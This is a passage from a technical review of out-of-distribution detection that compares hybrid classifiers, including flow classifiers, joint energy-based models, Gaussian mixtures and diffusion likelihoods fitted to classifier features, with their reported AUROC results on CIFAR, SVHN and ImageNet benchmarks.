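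In *Revisiting Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Schlumbom and Frank (2025) tried to reproduce the perfect scores. No code was available, so they filled gaps in the published description. They achieved good detection but not 100%, and concluded from their results that 100% is impossible on the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They found that the classifier and the flow work against each other, so the method is very sensitive to the balance between them. Without careful tuning, the features collapse, as expected if the encoder can raise their density by shrinking them.

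Schlumbom (2024) describes the replication at greater length in a master's thesis. Experiments on synthetic data showed that the encoder does not preserve input densities as the theory requires. The thesis also includes a more realistic test, on native and invasive stink bugs in New Zealand that look very similar. Detection was much worse on this test than on the standard benchmarks.

One way to avoid the conflict is to train the classifier first, freeze it, and then fit a flow to its features. The frozen encoder cannot shrink the features in response to the flow. *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that this beat the previous best method in every test. In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) fit such a flow in a single pass through the training data. With ImageNet as the normal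 data and photographs of textures as outliers, the flow's AUROC was 0.982. They report strong results mainly for outliers that, like these textures, differ greatly from the training data.

However, freezing the encoder may reduce performance. When Zhang, Li and colleagues froze OpenHybrid's encoder on CIFAR-10, the F-score, which also counts mistakes between the known classes, fell from 0.865 to 0.791.

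## Joint energy-based models

A flow has to be invertible, and the flow classifiers above gave up either accuracy or a useful density. An energy-based model doesn't have to be invertible and needs only a network that outputs a single number. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) pointed out that an ordinary classifier already provides such a number.

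### A density from the logits

A classifier with K classes outputs K logits, f(x)[1] to f(x)[K]. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Ordinary training therefore does not determine this shift, which can differ from one input to the next. Grathwohl and colleagues use it to represent a density. They define

p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

where Z is the unknown normalising constant. Summing over the classes and taking the logarithm gives

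log p(x) = log Σ exp(f(x)[y]) − log Z

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels the normalizing constant Z and gives the usual softmax, so the classifier is unchanged. The log-sum-exp of the logits is the energy score, and its negative is the energy E(x).

In the two-class example from the first section, logits of x and −x give the correct class probabilities for Gaussian classes centred on +1 and −1. Shifting both logits by −x²/2 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the energy score equal to the true log-density up to a constant. Both versions have the same classification loss, so training on labels alone does not favour the shifted version.

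*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) applies the energy score to ordinary classifiers and reports that it detects outliers better than confidence, the highest class probability. Elflein's master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021), sets out the argument for this. The logarithm of the confidence is the largest logit minus the energy score, so adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy score but not the confidence. Logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give a confidence of 0.881, but their energy scores are 2.13 and 12.13. This difference may well carry information about outliers, but without further training it is not guaranteed to reflect a density.

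### Training with the model's own samples

A joint energy-based model, or JEM, is a classifier trained to maximise log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first term is the standard classification objective. The second is harder because Z depends on the network's parameters θ, but its gradient does not require computing Z:

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = average of ∂E(x′)/∂θ over model samples x′ − ∂E(x)/∂θ

Following this gradient lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. The two effects cancel on average once the samples have the same distribution as the training data.

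To obtain samples, Grathwohl and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an image towards higher density and adds a little noise. Each training update has five steps:

1. Compute the classification loss on a batch of labelled images.
2. Take starting images from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples. With probability 0.05, start from uniform noise instead.
3. Move each starting image 20 times along the gradient of its energy score, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 each time.
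4. Update the network to lower the classification loss, raise the energy scores of the training images and lower those of the samples.
5. Put the new samples in the buffer.

The samples are biased for two reasons. Langevin dynamics is exact only in the limit of infinitely many, ever smaller steps, and 20 steps are far too few. The noise is also much too weak, so the sampler mostly climbs towards peaks of the density. The correct standard deviation for this step size would be about 1.4, which would swamp images whose pixel values range from −1 to 1.

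This bias affects only the density term, because the classification term needs no samples. That is why Grathwohl and colleagues split the objective this way. When they maximised log p(x|y) + log p(y) instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 30.1%.

Training is also slow and unstable. Each sampling step takes about as much computation as a training update of an ordinary classifier. Without the buffer, training needed at least 80 sampling steps per update to be stable, and even then it eventually diverged. Even with the buffer, the sampler occasionally drew an image with unusually high energy, whose gradient was orders of magnitude larger than the others and ruined the model. The researchers tried clipping the gradients and ignoring such images, but no variant of these fixes stabilised training without hurting performance. They usually restarted from a saved checkpoint with a different random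 seed, or doubled the number of sampling steps late in training.

It is hard to tell whether the density is improving, because the likelihood is unknown without Z. On CIFAR-10, generated images that had been in the buffer for a short time were almost always frogs, and old ones were almost always cars. The 100 generated images with the highest density were all cars, and within each class the highest-density images had a centred object on a white background. The model therefore gives simple images higher density, as other density models do.

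### Accuracy and outlier detection

The JEM classified CIFAR-10 with 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for a plain network of the same type. Most of this gap comes from removing batch normalisation, a standard technique that makes the output for one image depend on others in the batch. Removing it from the plain network reduced accuracy to 93.6%, so training the density accounts for only about 0.7 percentage points of the gap. Hybrids based on Glow and on a residual flow reached 67.6% and 70.3%. On CIFAR-100, the JEM was less accurate than the plain network (72.2% compared with 74.2%), but its confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, while the plain network's confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

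The table gives the AUROC of several scores for models trained on CIFAR-10. IGEBM is an earlier energy-based model, trained here without labels. The constant images are all zeros.

| Model | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Uniform noise | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| IGEBM | Density | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| JEM | Density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
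| Plain network | Top class probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| JEM | Top class probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Glow | Gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.99 | – |
| IGEBM | Gradient norm | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| JEM | Gradient norm | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The JEM's density does not rank house numbers as more normal than photographs, which is a large improvement on Glow. But its AUROC of 0.67 is weak, and the plain network reached 0.93 without a density. On the three real sets of outliers, the JEM's top class probability also detects outliers better than its density does. Density is clearly better only on uniform noise, which the JEM often classifies with high confidence.

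### The gradient-norm score

To improve on density, Grathwohl and colleagues proposed rejecting inputs for which the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the pixels is large. Z is the same for every input, so it does not affect this gradient. They reasoned that the density must change quickly around a high-density image outside the typical set, and more slowly within the set.

This reasoning holds for some distributions but not others. In Kamkari and colleagues' example of a disc and a needle, the gradient is large in the thin directions. The needle has two thin directions and the disc has one, so points on the needle typically have larger gradients, and the score correctly marks them as less normal. For a standard Gaussian, however, the gradient at x is −x, so its length is the distance from the origin. The score therefore ranks the origin as the most normal point, as density does.

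The results are similarly mixed. For the JEM, the gradient norm outperforms density on every real set of outliers, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.83. For Glow, it detects house numbers almost perfectly but ranks celebrity faces as more normal than CIFAR-10 images. For IGEBM, it ranks every constant image as more normal than the photographs, as expected if constant images lie on a flat part of the density.

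### Inputs far from the training data

As the first section explained, every logit of a ReLU network eventually becomes a linear function of t along a ray of points tx. The energy score is the log-sum-exp of the logits, so it always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus ln K. If any logit rises along the ray, the energy score rises without bound and the implied density grows exponentially.

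Such a density cannot be normalised over the whole input space. If a logit rises in one direction, it also rises in nearby directions. Together these directions form a cone of infinite volume in which the density keeps growing, so Z is infinite. Restricting inputs to a bounded range, such as valid pixel values, makes Z finite, but the most remote inputs in that range can still have the highest density.

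In the two-class example with logits x and −x, the energy score is 0.69 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 10. The outlier at x = 10 therefore has an implied density about 11,000 times higher than the point between the classes, although its true density is about 5 × 10¹⁷ times lower. Ordinary classifiers are prone to this error because each training example raises the correct logit by as much as it lowers all the others combined, so training pushes the logits apart without directly lowering their average.

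In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021), Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues tested this with images whose pixel values ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR) rather than AUROC. With equal numbers of normal images and outliers, guessing gives an AUC-PR of about 0.5, and a completely inverted ranking gives 1 − ln 2, or 0.307. The energy scores of ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST both had an AUC-PR of 0.307, so they ranked practically every unscaled image as more normal than the real test images, while Glow detected all the unscaled images.

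Training the density improves outlier detection, but not reliably. On the same CIFAR-10 test, joint models scored between 0.307 and 0.921, depending on how the researchers trained the density term. Giving classification more weight made the density grow exponentially with distance from the data.

Changing the last layer can prevent this growth. Elflein adapts a design by Meinke and colleagues in which the last hidden layer ends in a ReLU and all the weights after it are negative. The hidden values cannot be negative, so along a ray each one eventually rises or stays constant. As long as at least one rises, every logit falls and the density tends to zero. The restriction need not reduce accuracy, because subtracting the same large values from every class's weights makes them all negative but shifts all the logits equally, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

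A density that fades with distance can also correct overconfidence. Elflein's Energy-Prior Network adds 1 to each exponentiated logit before normalising:

p(y|x) = (1 + exp(f(x)[y])) / (K + Σ exp(f(x)[k]))

If all the logits decrease as inputs move away from the data, every class probability tends to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With FashionMNIST as the normal data, the network detected unscaled images perfectly, while an ordinary classifier's confidence had an AUC-PR of only 0.337. But two versions of the network reached 90.4% and 83.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.3% for the ordinary classifier. They were also badly underconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 17 percentage points for one version and 69 for the other.

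### Why energy models do better on SVHN

Energy-based models might detect house numbers better than flows for several reasons. They can ignore directions in which images vary without changing their content, whereas an invertible flow has to model every direction. A JEM also learns from labels, which may draw its attention to content rather than texture. Elflein and colleagues tested these ideas with three methods for training the density:

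- Contrastive divergence uses Langevin samples and a buffer, as in the original JEM.
- Sliced score matching fits the gradient of the log-density along random directions and needs no samples.
- VERA trains a second network to generate the samples.

Each kind of model was trained on pixels alone, on pixels with an added classification loss, and on features from a separately trained classifier. The table gives the AUC-PR on the two standard failure cases.

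| Training data and outliers | Method | Pixels | Pixels and labels | Classifier features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Glow | 0.316 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Contrastive divergence | 0.607 | 0.451 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Score matching | 0.458 | 0.465 | 0.747 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | VERA | 0.373 | 0.384 | 0.836 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | Glow | 0.490 | – | – |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | Contrastive divergence | 0.317 | 0.835 | 0.931 |
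| FashionMNIST, MNIST | Score matching | 0.679 | 0.992 | 0.956 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | VERA | 0.675 | 0.996 | 0.885 |

On pixels alone, the energy-based models have no consistent advantage over flows. On average across all the image and tabular tests, contrastive divergence did 11.9% better than flows and VERA did 4.3% better, but score matching did 4.3% worse. All three models reduce an image to a single number, so being free to discard information evidently isn't enough to beat flows consistently. Even the best result on SVHN, 0.607, is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 0.246 between training runs.

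Labels greatly improve outlier detection on FashionMNIST, but they barely help on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and they make contrastive divergence perform worse there. This suggests that labels were not the main reason for the original JEM's success on SVHN. Grathwohl and colleagues' results also suggest this, because IGEBM, which used no labels, had an AUROC of 0.63, close to the JEM's 0.67. Labels may matter more for CIFAR-100, where IGEBM scored 0.50 and the JEM 0.67.

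IGEBM, the JEM and the best of the pixel-only models on SVHN all used Langevin samples. Their advantage may arise because the sampler finds smooth images with high density and training then lowers their density, whereas maximum-likelihood training of a flow never penalises specific images. Nobody has tested this directly. If it is right, the advantage comes partly from a biased sampler rather than from a more accurate density. Wang and colleagues' caution that a better ranking of SVHN need not mean a better density would then apply.

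The choice of features has a much clearer effect. Moving from pixels to classifier features improved the results in all six comparisons in the table. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) similarly reports that an energy-based model fitted to a pretrained classifier's features matched or beat strong detectors on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 benchmarks.

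Another way to discourage reliance on local patterns is to narrow the network. When Elflein and colleagues compressed the output of each block to a fifth of its size, the AUC-PR on real outliers rose by 15% to 20% for CIFAR-10 models, depending on the training method, and by 2% to 68% for FashionMNIST models. They also found that energy-based models trained without labels gave higher density to smoother artificial noise images, while smoothness made little difference to a model trained with labels.

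The reported gains from classifier features are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected their models using validation images from some of the outlier sets, including MNIST but not SVHN.

### More accurate and more robust versions

Later work has largely closed the accuracy gap. In *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, Yang, Su and Ji (2022) found that a JEM's energy changes extremely sharply when its parameters change slightly, which often goes with poor generalisation. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, which first finds a small change to the parameters that raises the loss, then updates the original parameters using the gradient at the changed ones. This favours parameters whose neighbours also have low loss.

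They also stopped training the density on cropped and padded images. Such images help a classifier generalise, but the JEM had been learning their density, and its samples showed the same cropping and padding.

The resulting model reached 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only five sampling steps, and 96.1% with 20. An ordinary classifier was still slightly more accurate, at 96.2%, or 97.2% when it also used sharpness-aware minimisation. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, fell from 38.4 for the original JEM to 9.41 with five steps. More sampling steps improved accuracy but made the images worse. Yang and colleagues also report better outlier detection than the original JEM.

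In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the average difference in energy between adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction, and their originals. The difference was 10.18 for an ordinary classifier, 5.93 for the original JEM and 2.66 for the version by Yang and colleagues. Accuracy under attack rose in the same order, from 0.06% to 7.28% to 43.64%.

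Their own method reduces the energy difference directly. During training, it searches for altered images with high energy, then updates the network to lower their energy to that of the originals. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the difference to 0.89 and raised accuracy under the same attack to 66.12%. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, they report 68.76% accuracy, 10.78 points above the best earlier adversarially trained classifier. AutoAttack is usually the harder test, so the two accuracy figures may come from different settings.

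This robustness conflicts with using energy to detect attacks. Detection works only if altered images have unusually high energy, but the training removes that difference by design. The system must then classify the altered images correctly, because it can no longer reject them.

### Recent uses for vision research and tables

Because a JEM uses one network for both tasks, researchers can vary the balance between them without changing the architecture. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained JEMs with 11 values of a weight α, from pure classification at 0 to pure density modelling at 1. They rescaled the density term so that its gradients were similar in size to those of the classification term, since the raw sizes can differ by orders of magnitude.

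They compared the models with people on six benchmarks, including judgments of similarity and gloss, uncertainty about ambiguous images, and the parts of an image used to recognise an object. On every benchmark, the model that best matched people had an intermediate weight, between about 0.3 and 0.8.

Although flows learn local patterns, density training need not favour texture over shape. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, hybrid models trained with more weight on density relied more on shape. The best hybrids chose the shape in nearly 70% of cases, compared with about 96% for people. However, these models worked on features from a pretrained autoencoder rather than on pixels, and the researchers did not test whether the models' densities could detect outliers.

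d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, trained JEMs on 29 tabular data sets. One version avoids sampling during training by using energy discrepancy. It adds noise to a real row, adds noise again to produce several altered rows, and trains the network to give the real row lower energy than the altered ones. All the altered rows can be processed in parallel, so there is no chain of Langevin steps to diverge.

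On five large tables, this version had an accuracy of 0.854, about the same as a plain network (0.853) and XGBoost (0.854), a strong method based on decision trees. On 24 small tables, its accuracy was 0.829, compared with 0.822 for the plain network, and its average negative log-likelihood for the correct class was 0.86, compared with 1.52. A version trained with Langevin samples lowered this to 0.49. The density term seems to prevent overconfidence when data are scarce, although d'Hondt and colleagues took few other measures against overfitting, which probably made the plain network look worse.

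The generated rows were much less convincing. The researchers trained a classifier to tell them from real rows and converted its success into a score. On the large tables, real data scored 0.996, a probabilistic circuit scored 0.79, and no energy-based model scored above 0.16. On the small tables, the energy-based models scored between 0.48 and 0.59, and real data scored 0.97. Either the densities or the samplers must be inaccurate, but these scores are not enough to determine which. The study did not test outlier detection, so it is unclear whether the better-behaved likelihoods of tabular data would make a JEM's density more useful for rejecting unfamiliar rows.

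## Mixture models and densities fitted to classifier features

Far from the training data, an ordinary classifier's energy score can grow without limit, and its confidence can approach 1. But the density of a Gaussian mixture eventually falls in every direction, at a rate computable from its parameters. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) use this property to correct a network's confidence by combining the network with two mixtures, one for normal images and one for outliers.

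### Paired mixtures

If an input x is normal, the network supplies its class probabilities, p(y|x, in). If x is an outlier, the model gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. Bayes' theorem weights these two cases by how well each mixture accounts for x:

p(y|x) = [p(y|x, in) p(x|in) + (λ/K) p(x|out)] / [p(x|in) + λ p(x|out)]

Here λ is the assumed number of outliers per normal input, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The outlier term adds the same amount to every class, so it lowers confidence but never changes which class is most likely.

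The mixtures affect the result only through the ratio R = p(x|in)/p(x|out), which is a likelihood ratio with the outlier mixture as the reference model. Even if the network is certain of its answer, the corrected confidence cannot exceed

(1/K)(1 + (K − 1)R/λ)

This limit tends to 1/K as R tends to zero, which happens far from the data if every Gaussian in the outlier mixture is wider than every Gaussian in the normal mixture.

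Suppose x is one-dimensional and each mixture is a single Gaussian centred on 0, with standard deviation 1 for normal inputs and 10 for outliers. At x = 20, the exponent is −200 for the normal density and −2 for the outlier density. The outlier density's peak is also one tenth as high, so R = 10 × e⁻¹⁹⁸, or about e⁻¹⁹⁶. The table shows the corrected confidence for two classes when the network assigns probability 1 to one of them.

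| Input x | R | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.955 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 0.930 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.552 |
| 5 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.50002 |
| 20 | 10⁻⁸⁵ | 0.5 |

If the two widths were swapped, R would grow with distance and the model would keep the network's overconfidence. Meinke and Hein prevent this during training by widening any outlier Gaussian that is less than twice as wide as the widest inlier Gaussian. They also prove upper bounds on confidence that hold throughout neighbourhoods around noise images.

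### Outliers near the data

The guarantee does not help with outliers close to normal inputs. In the table, an outlier at x = 1 gets a confidence of 0.930. With more dimensions, the region close to normal inputs can be large. Suppose both Gaussians are centred on the origin in 3,072 dimensions, with standard deviations 1 and 2. Their densities are equal about 75 units from the origin. Normal samples lie about 55 units away and samples from the outlier Gaussian about 111, so the model separates them almost perfectly. But it treats nearly everything within 75 units as certainly normal, including the origin, where R is 2³⁰⁷².

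Performance on near outliers therefore depends on how well the mixtures describe images. Meinke and Hein used 100 Gaussians in each mixture and fitted them to pixels, with distances rescaled by the covariance of the normal images. They trained the mixtures jointly with the network, using the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset as outliers. They acknowledge that such mixtures are less powerful than deep density models, but nobody knew how to control a deep model's density far from its training data.

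The table gives the AUROC of the corrected confidence and of two alternatives. "Flat on outliers" is a network without mixtures, trained to give equal class probabilities on the same outlier images.

| Training set | Outliers | Ordinary network | Flat on outliers | Paired mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 0.968 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.958 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
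| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.953 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.786 | 0.816 | 0.802 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.978 |

The mixtures make detection of noise perfect, but they do not help with photographs similar to the training data. For those photographs, the improvement over the ordinary network probably comes from the outlier images used in training. The correction raised the error on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 5.6% for the ordinary network to 5.8%.

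### One Gaussian per class

A mixture fits the features inside a trained classifier more easily than it fits pixels. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) fits one Gaussian per class to the output of the last hidden layer, with a separate mean for each class and a shared covariance matrix. The outlier score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which measures distance relative to the spread of the features in each direction.

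Lee and colleagues justify treating the features as Gaussian by pointing out that, as in Bishop's two-class example, Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give logits that are linear in the features, as they are in a network's last layer. The converse does not hold, because many other feature distributions give the same class probabilities. They therefore say only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was as accurate as the network's own predictions.

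For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this score had an AUROC of 0.939 on SVHN, compared with 0.899 for confidence. Two additions raised the AUROC to 0.991. One slightly alters each test image to improve its score, which separates normal images from outliers more clearly. The other combines scores from several layers, with weights learned from validation data.

Meinke and Hein obtained only 0.915 on the same pair of data sets, while their ordinary network's confidence scored 0.958. They used just the last layer and tuned the method once on general images rather than separately for each set of outliers. They suggest that these differences may explain the lower result.

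### Correcting the mixture with an energy function

Real features need not form Gaussian clusters. Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep the mixture q(z) as a starting point and multiply it by a learned correction:

p(z) = q(z) exp(−E(z)) / Z

Here z is the feature vector and E is a small neural network. The total energy is −log q(z) + E(z), so E only has to learn to correct the mixture's errors. The classifier stays fixed. Lafon and colleagues train E with Langevin samples, as in a JEM, but start each sample from the mixture rather than from noise or a buffer. They also penalise the average square of E to keep the correction small.

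Starting from the mixture helps because Langevin samplers often miss some of the clusters in the data. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* includes a two-dimensional test with nine separate clusters, in which an energy model trained without the mixture struggled to cover all nine, while the corrected mixture recovered them. The mixture also makes the density decrease far from the data, provided the correction does not outweigh it.

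The table gives the AUROC of the mixture, of an energy model trained without it, and of the corrected mixture.

| Training set | Outliers | Mixture | Energy model | Corrected mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.890 | 0.894 | 0.898 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.924 | 0.938 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.924 | 0.845 | 0.922 |
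| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.964 | 0.910 | 0.967 |

The mixture alone detects house numbers very well but is weaker on outliers that resemble the training data. The energy model does slightly better on these near outliers but much worse on textures and house numbers when trained on CIFAR-100. The correction keeps most of the strengths of both models, but it improves only slightly on the mixture.

With a threshold that accepts 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images, the mixture also accepted 35.1% of outliers on average, and the corrected mixture accepted 31.5%. Lafon and colleagues then combined the corrected mixture with two other corrected scores, the energy score from the logits and a mixture fitted to how much the features vary across each image. The combined score accepted 23.5% of outliers, so combining different measurements helped more than refining one.

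The mixture also needs far less data. Cutting the CIFAR-100 training set to a tenth of its size lowered the AUROC by 0.12 for the energy model but only 0.003 for the mixture.

### What the encoder discards

The mixture gives low density to features far from those of the training data but, as with OpenHybrid, the network may map an input far from the training data to typical features. Suppose the first of two coordinates is enough to separate the classes. If the classifier ignores the second, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1000) have identical features, so any density over those features is the same for both.

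The same thing happens with images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The classifier had learned nothing that separates dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost entirely. Fitting one Gaussian per class to the features detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

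To estimate how much information is missing in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both normal images and outliers, which a real detector could not do. The normal images came from ImageNet and the outliers from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes. Even with features from a very large model, the classifier had an AUROC below 0.95. They call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might have separated the outliers from the normal images better.

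The information an encoder discards depends on its training. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, fitted diffusion models to CIFAR-10 features from three encoders: CLIP, trained on images paired with text; DINOv2, trained on images without labels; and ResNet-50, a standard classifier. The table gives the AUROC of the likelihood. The last column uses CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage such as blur.

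| Encoder | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Damaged CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

DINOv2 is the best of the three at detecting new classes, but it detects almost no image damage because its developers designed its features to stay the same when an image is damaged. If the classifier still recognises a damaged image, rejecting it would be a mistake, so missing the damage is harmless. Missing it is a problem if the purpose is to notice a failing camera.

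Bhuyan combines the encoders by converting each likelihood to the fraction of normal images with a lower likelihood, then using the smallest fraction as the score. An image therefore looks suspicious if its likelihood is unusually low under any encoder. The combined score had an AUROC of at least 0.94 on each of four kinds of outlier, including all three in the table.

### Diffusion likelihood on features

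If likelihood fails on pixels because it depends on low-level detail, it should work on features from an encoder that removes this detail. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues tested this with diffusion models in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025). A model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels gave images of house numbers higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. When they instead trained a model on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier, the CIFAR-10 images had higher likelihood.

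They then used ImageNet as the normal data and averaged the AUROC over four sets of outliers. The table compares the diffusion likelihood with two simpler scores, the distance to the nearest training features and a score based on one Gaussian per class. The Gaussian score needs class labels, so it has no result for the last three encoders, which were trained without labels.

| Encoder | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Gaussian per class |
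|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.960 |
| Swin | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.883 |
| BiT | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.866 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 | – |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 | – |
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 | – |

Likelihood on features can be a good outlier score, but how well it works depends mostly on the encoder. Ding and colleagues point out that the AUROC varies far more between encoders than between methods. On all four encoders trained with labels, the Gaussians beat the much more flexible diffusion model. Giving the diffusion model the predicted class raised its AUROC on ViT features to 0.964, slightly above the Gaussians', but it still scored below them on the other three encoders.

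Results from Järve and colleagues support this reading. Their diffusion model, fitted to the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier, had an AUROC of 0.869 on CIFAR-100, and 0.731 with the data sets swapped. Both are far better than the AUROC of about 0.5 from flows fitted to pixels. But the uncorrected mixture of Lafon and colleagues scored slightly higher, at 0.890 and 0.736, on features from a somewhat larger network of the same type.

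Likelihoods computed on features can also rank outliers as more normal than in-distribution images. On features from MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images, the diffusion likelihood had an AUROC of 0.414 for iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, so it scored them as more normal than ImageNet images more often than not.

The encoder also has to suit the kind of image. In a test that treated healthy tissue as normal and tumours as outliers, the AUROC was 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images but 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

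The strong ViT result may be partly due to the encoder's training data. The supervised encoders were trained on ImageNet-21K, which covers many more classes than the 1,000 that count as normal, so they had probably learned to recognise some of the outliers. Li and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, whose outliers come from that same dataset.

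### When a worse fit detects better

Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. The likelihood of normal test images fell, as expected from a worse model, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

With the identity matrix, the score depends only on Euclidean distance. *COMBOOD* (2026) describes a similar effect from adding a large constant to the diagonal of the covariance. The fitted covariance divides the distance in each direction by the spread of normal features, so every direction gets equal weight. Euclidean distance gives more weight to directions in which the features vary widely.

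Replacing the correct covariance with the identity matrix can improve outlier detection even when it makes the density model worse. Suppose that normal inputs have one wide feature with standard deviation 10 and 500 narrow features with standard deviation 0.1, all independent Gaussians with mean 0. Outliers differ only in the wide feature, whose mean is 30. Under the correct covariance, the squared distance of normal inputs averages 501 with a standard deviation of about 32, and the shift adds an average of only 9, so the AUROC is 0.58. With the identity matrix, the narrow features contribute little to the distance and the AUROC rises to 0.97, although the model's average log-likelihood on normal inputs is about 950 nats lower.

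The advantage reverses if the outliers differ only in the narrow features, each by half a standard deviation. The correct covariance then gives an AUROC of 0.99 and the identity matrix about 0.51.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that irrelevant directions in the features make outliers harder to detect. They kept only the directions in which the features of normal images and outliers together varied most, choosing the number of directions that worked best for each set of outliers. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. However, directions that suited ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs, so choosing the directions requires knowing the outliers.

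Two other explanations are possible. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) argues that unusual training examples can stretch the fitted covariance towards some outliers, making those outliers look closer. The covariance can also be inaccurate when there are few examples. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), shrinking the covariance helped detect unfamiliar user requests with only five or ten examples per class. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the ImageNet result, because ImageNet has over a million training images and the likelihood of test images fell as the covariance shrank.

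### Whether the two results conflict

Ding and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained diffusion models on DINOv2 features, choosing each model's depth, learning rate and training time at random, and found that models with fewer bits per dimension on normal images detected outliers better. They say that Zhang and colleagues' finding that a better density can be a worse detector does not hold for representations.

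The two experiments are compatible because they change the fit in different ways. A poorly trained diffusion model probably has errors in many directions, and better training removes errors that make outliers harder to distinguish from normal features. Shrinking a covariance is one specific change, which helps if the outliers differ from normal features mainly in the directions where normal features vary most. The experiments also used different encoders and outliers.

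The general claim by Ding and colleagues is too broad, however, because the features of a ResNet-50 are also a representation, and the result of Li and colleagues is a counterexample. But this counterexample does not show that a worse fit usually helps. Lee and colleagues found that the fitted covariance beat Euclidean distance with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and TinyImageNet as the outliers. *MahaVar* (2026) describes a method by Müller and Hein that rescales every feature vector to the same length. The rescaling is meant to make the classes closer to Gaussian, and it also improves detection.

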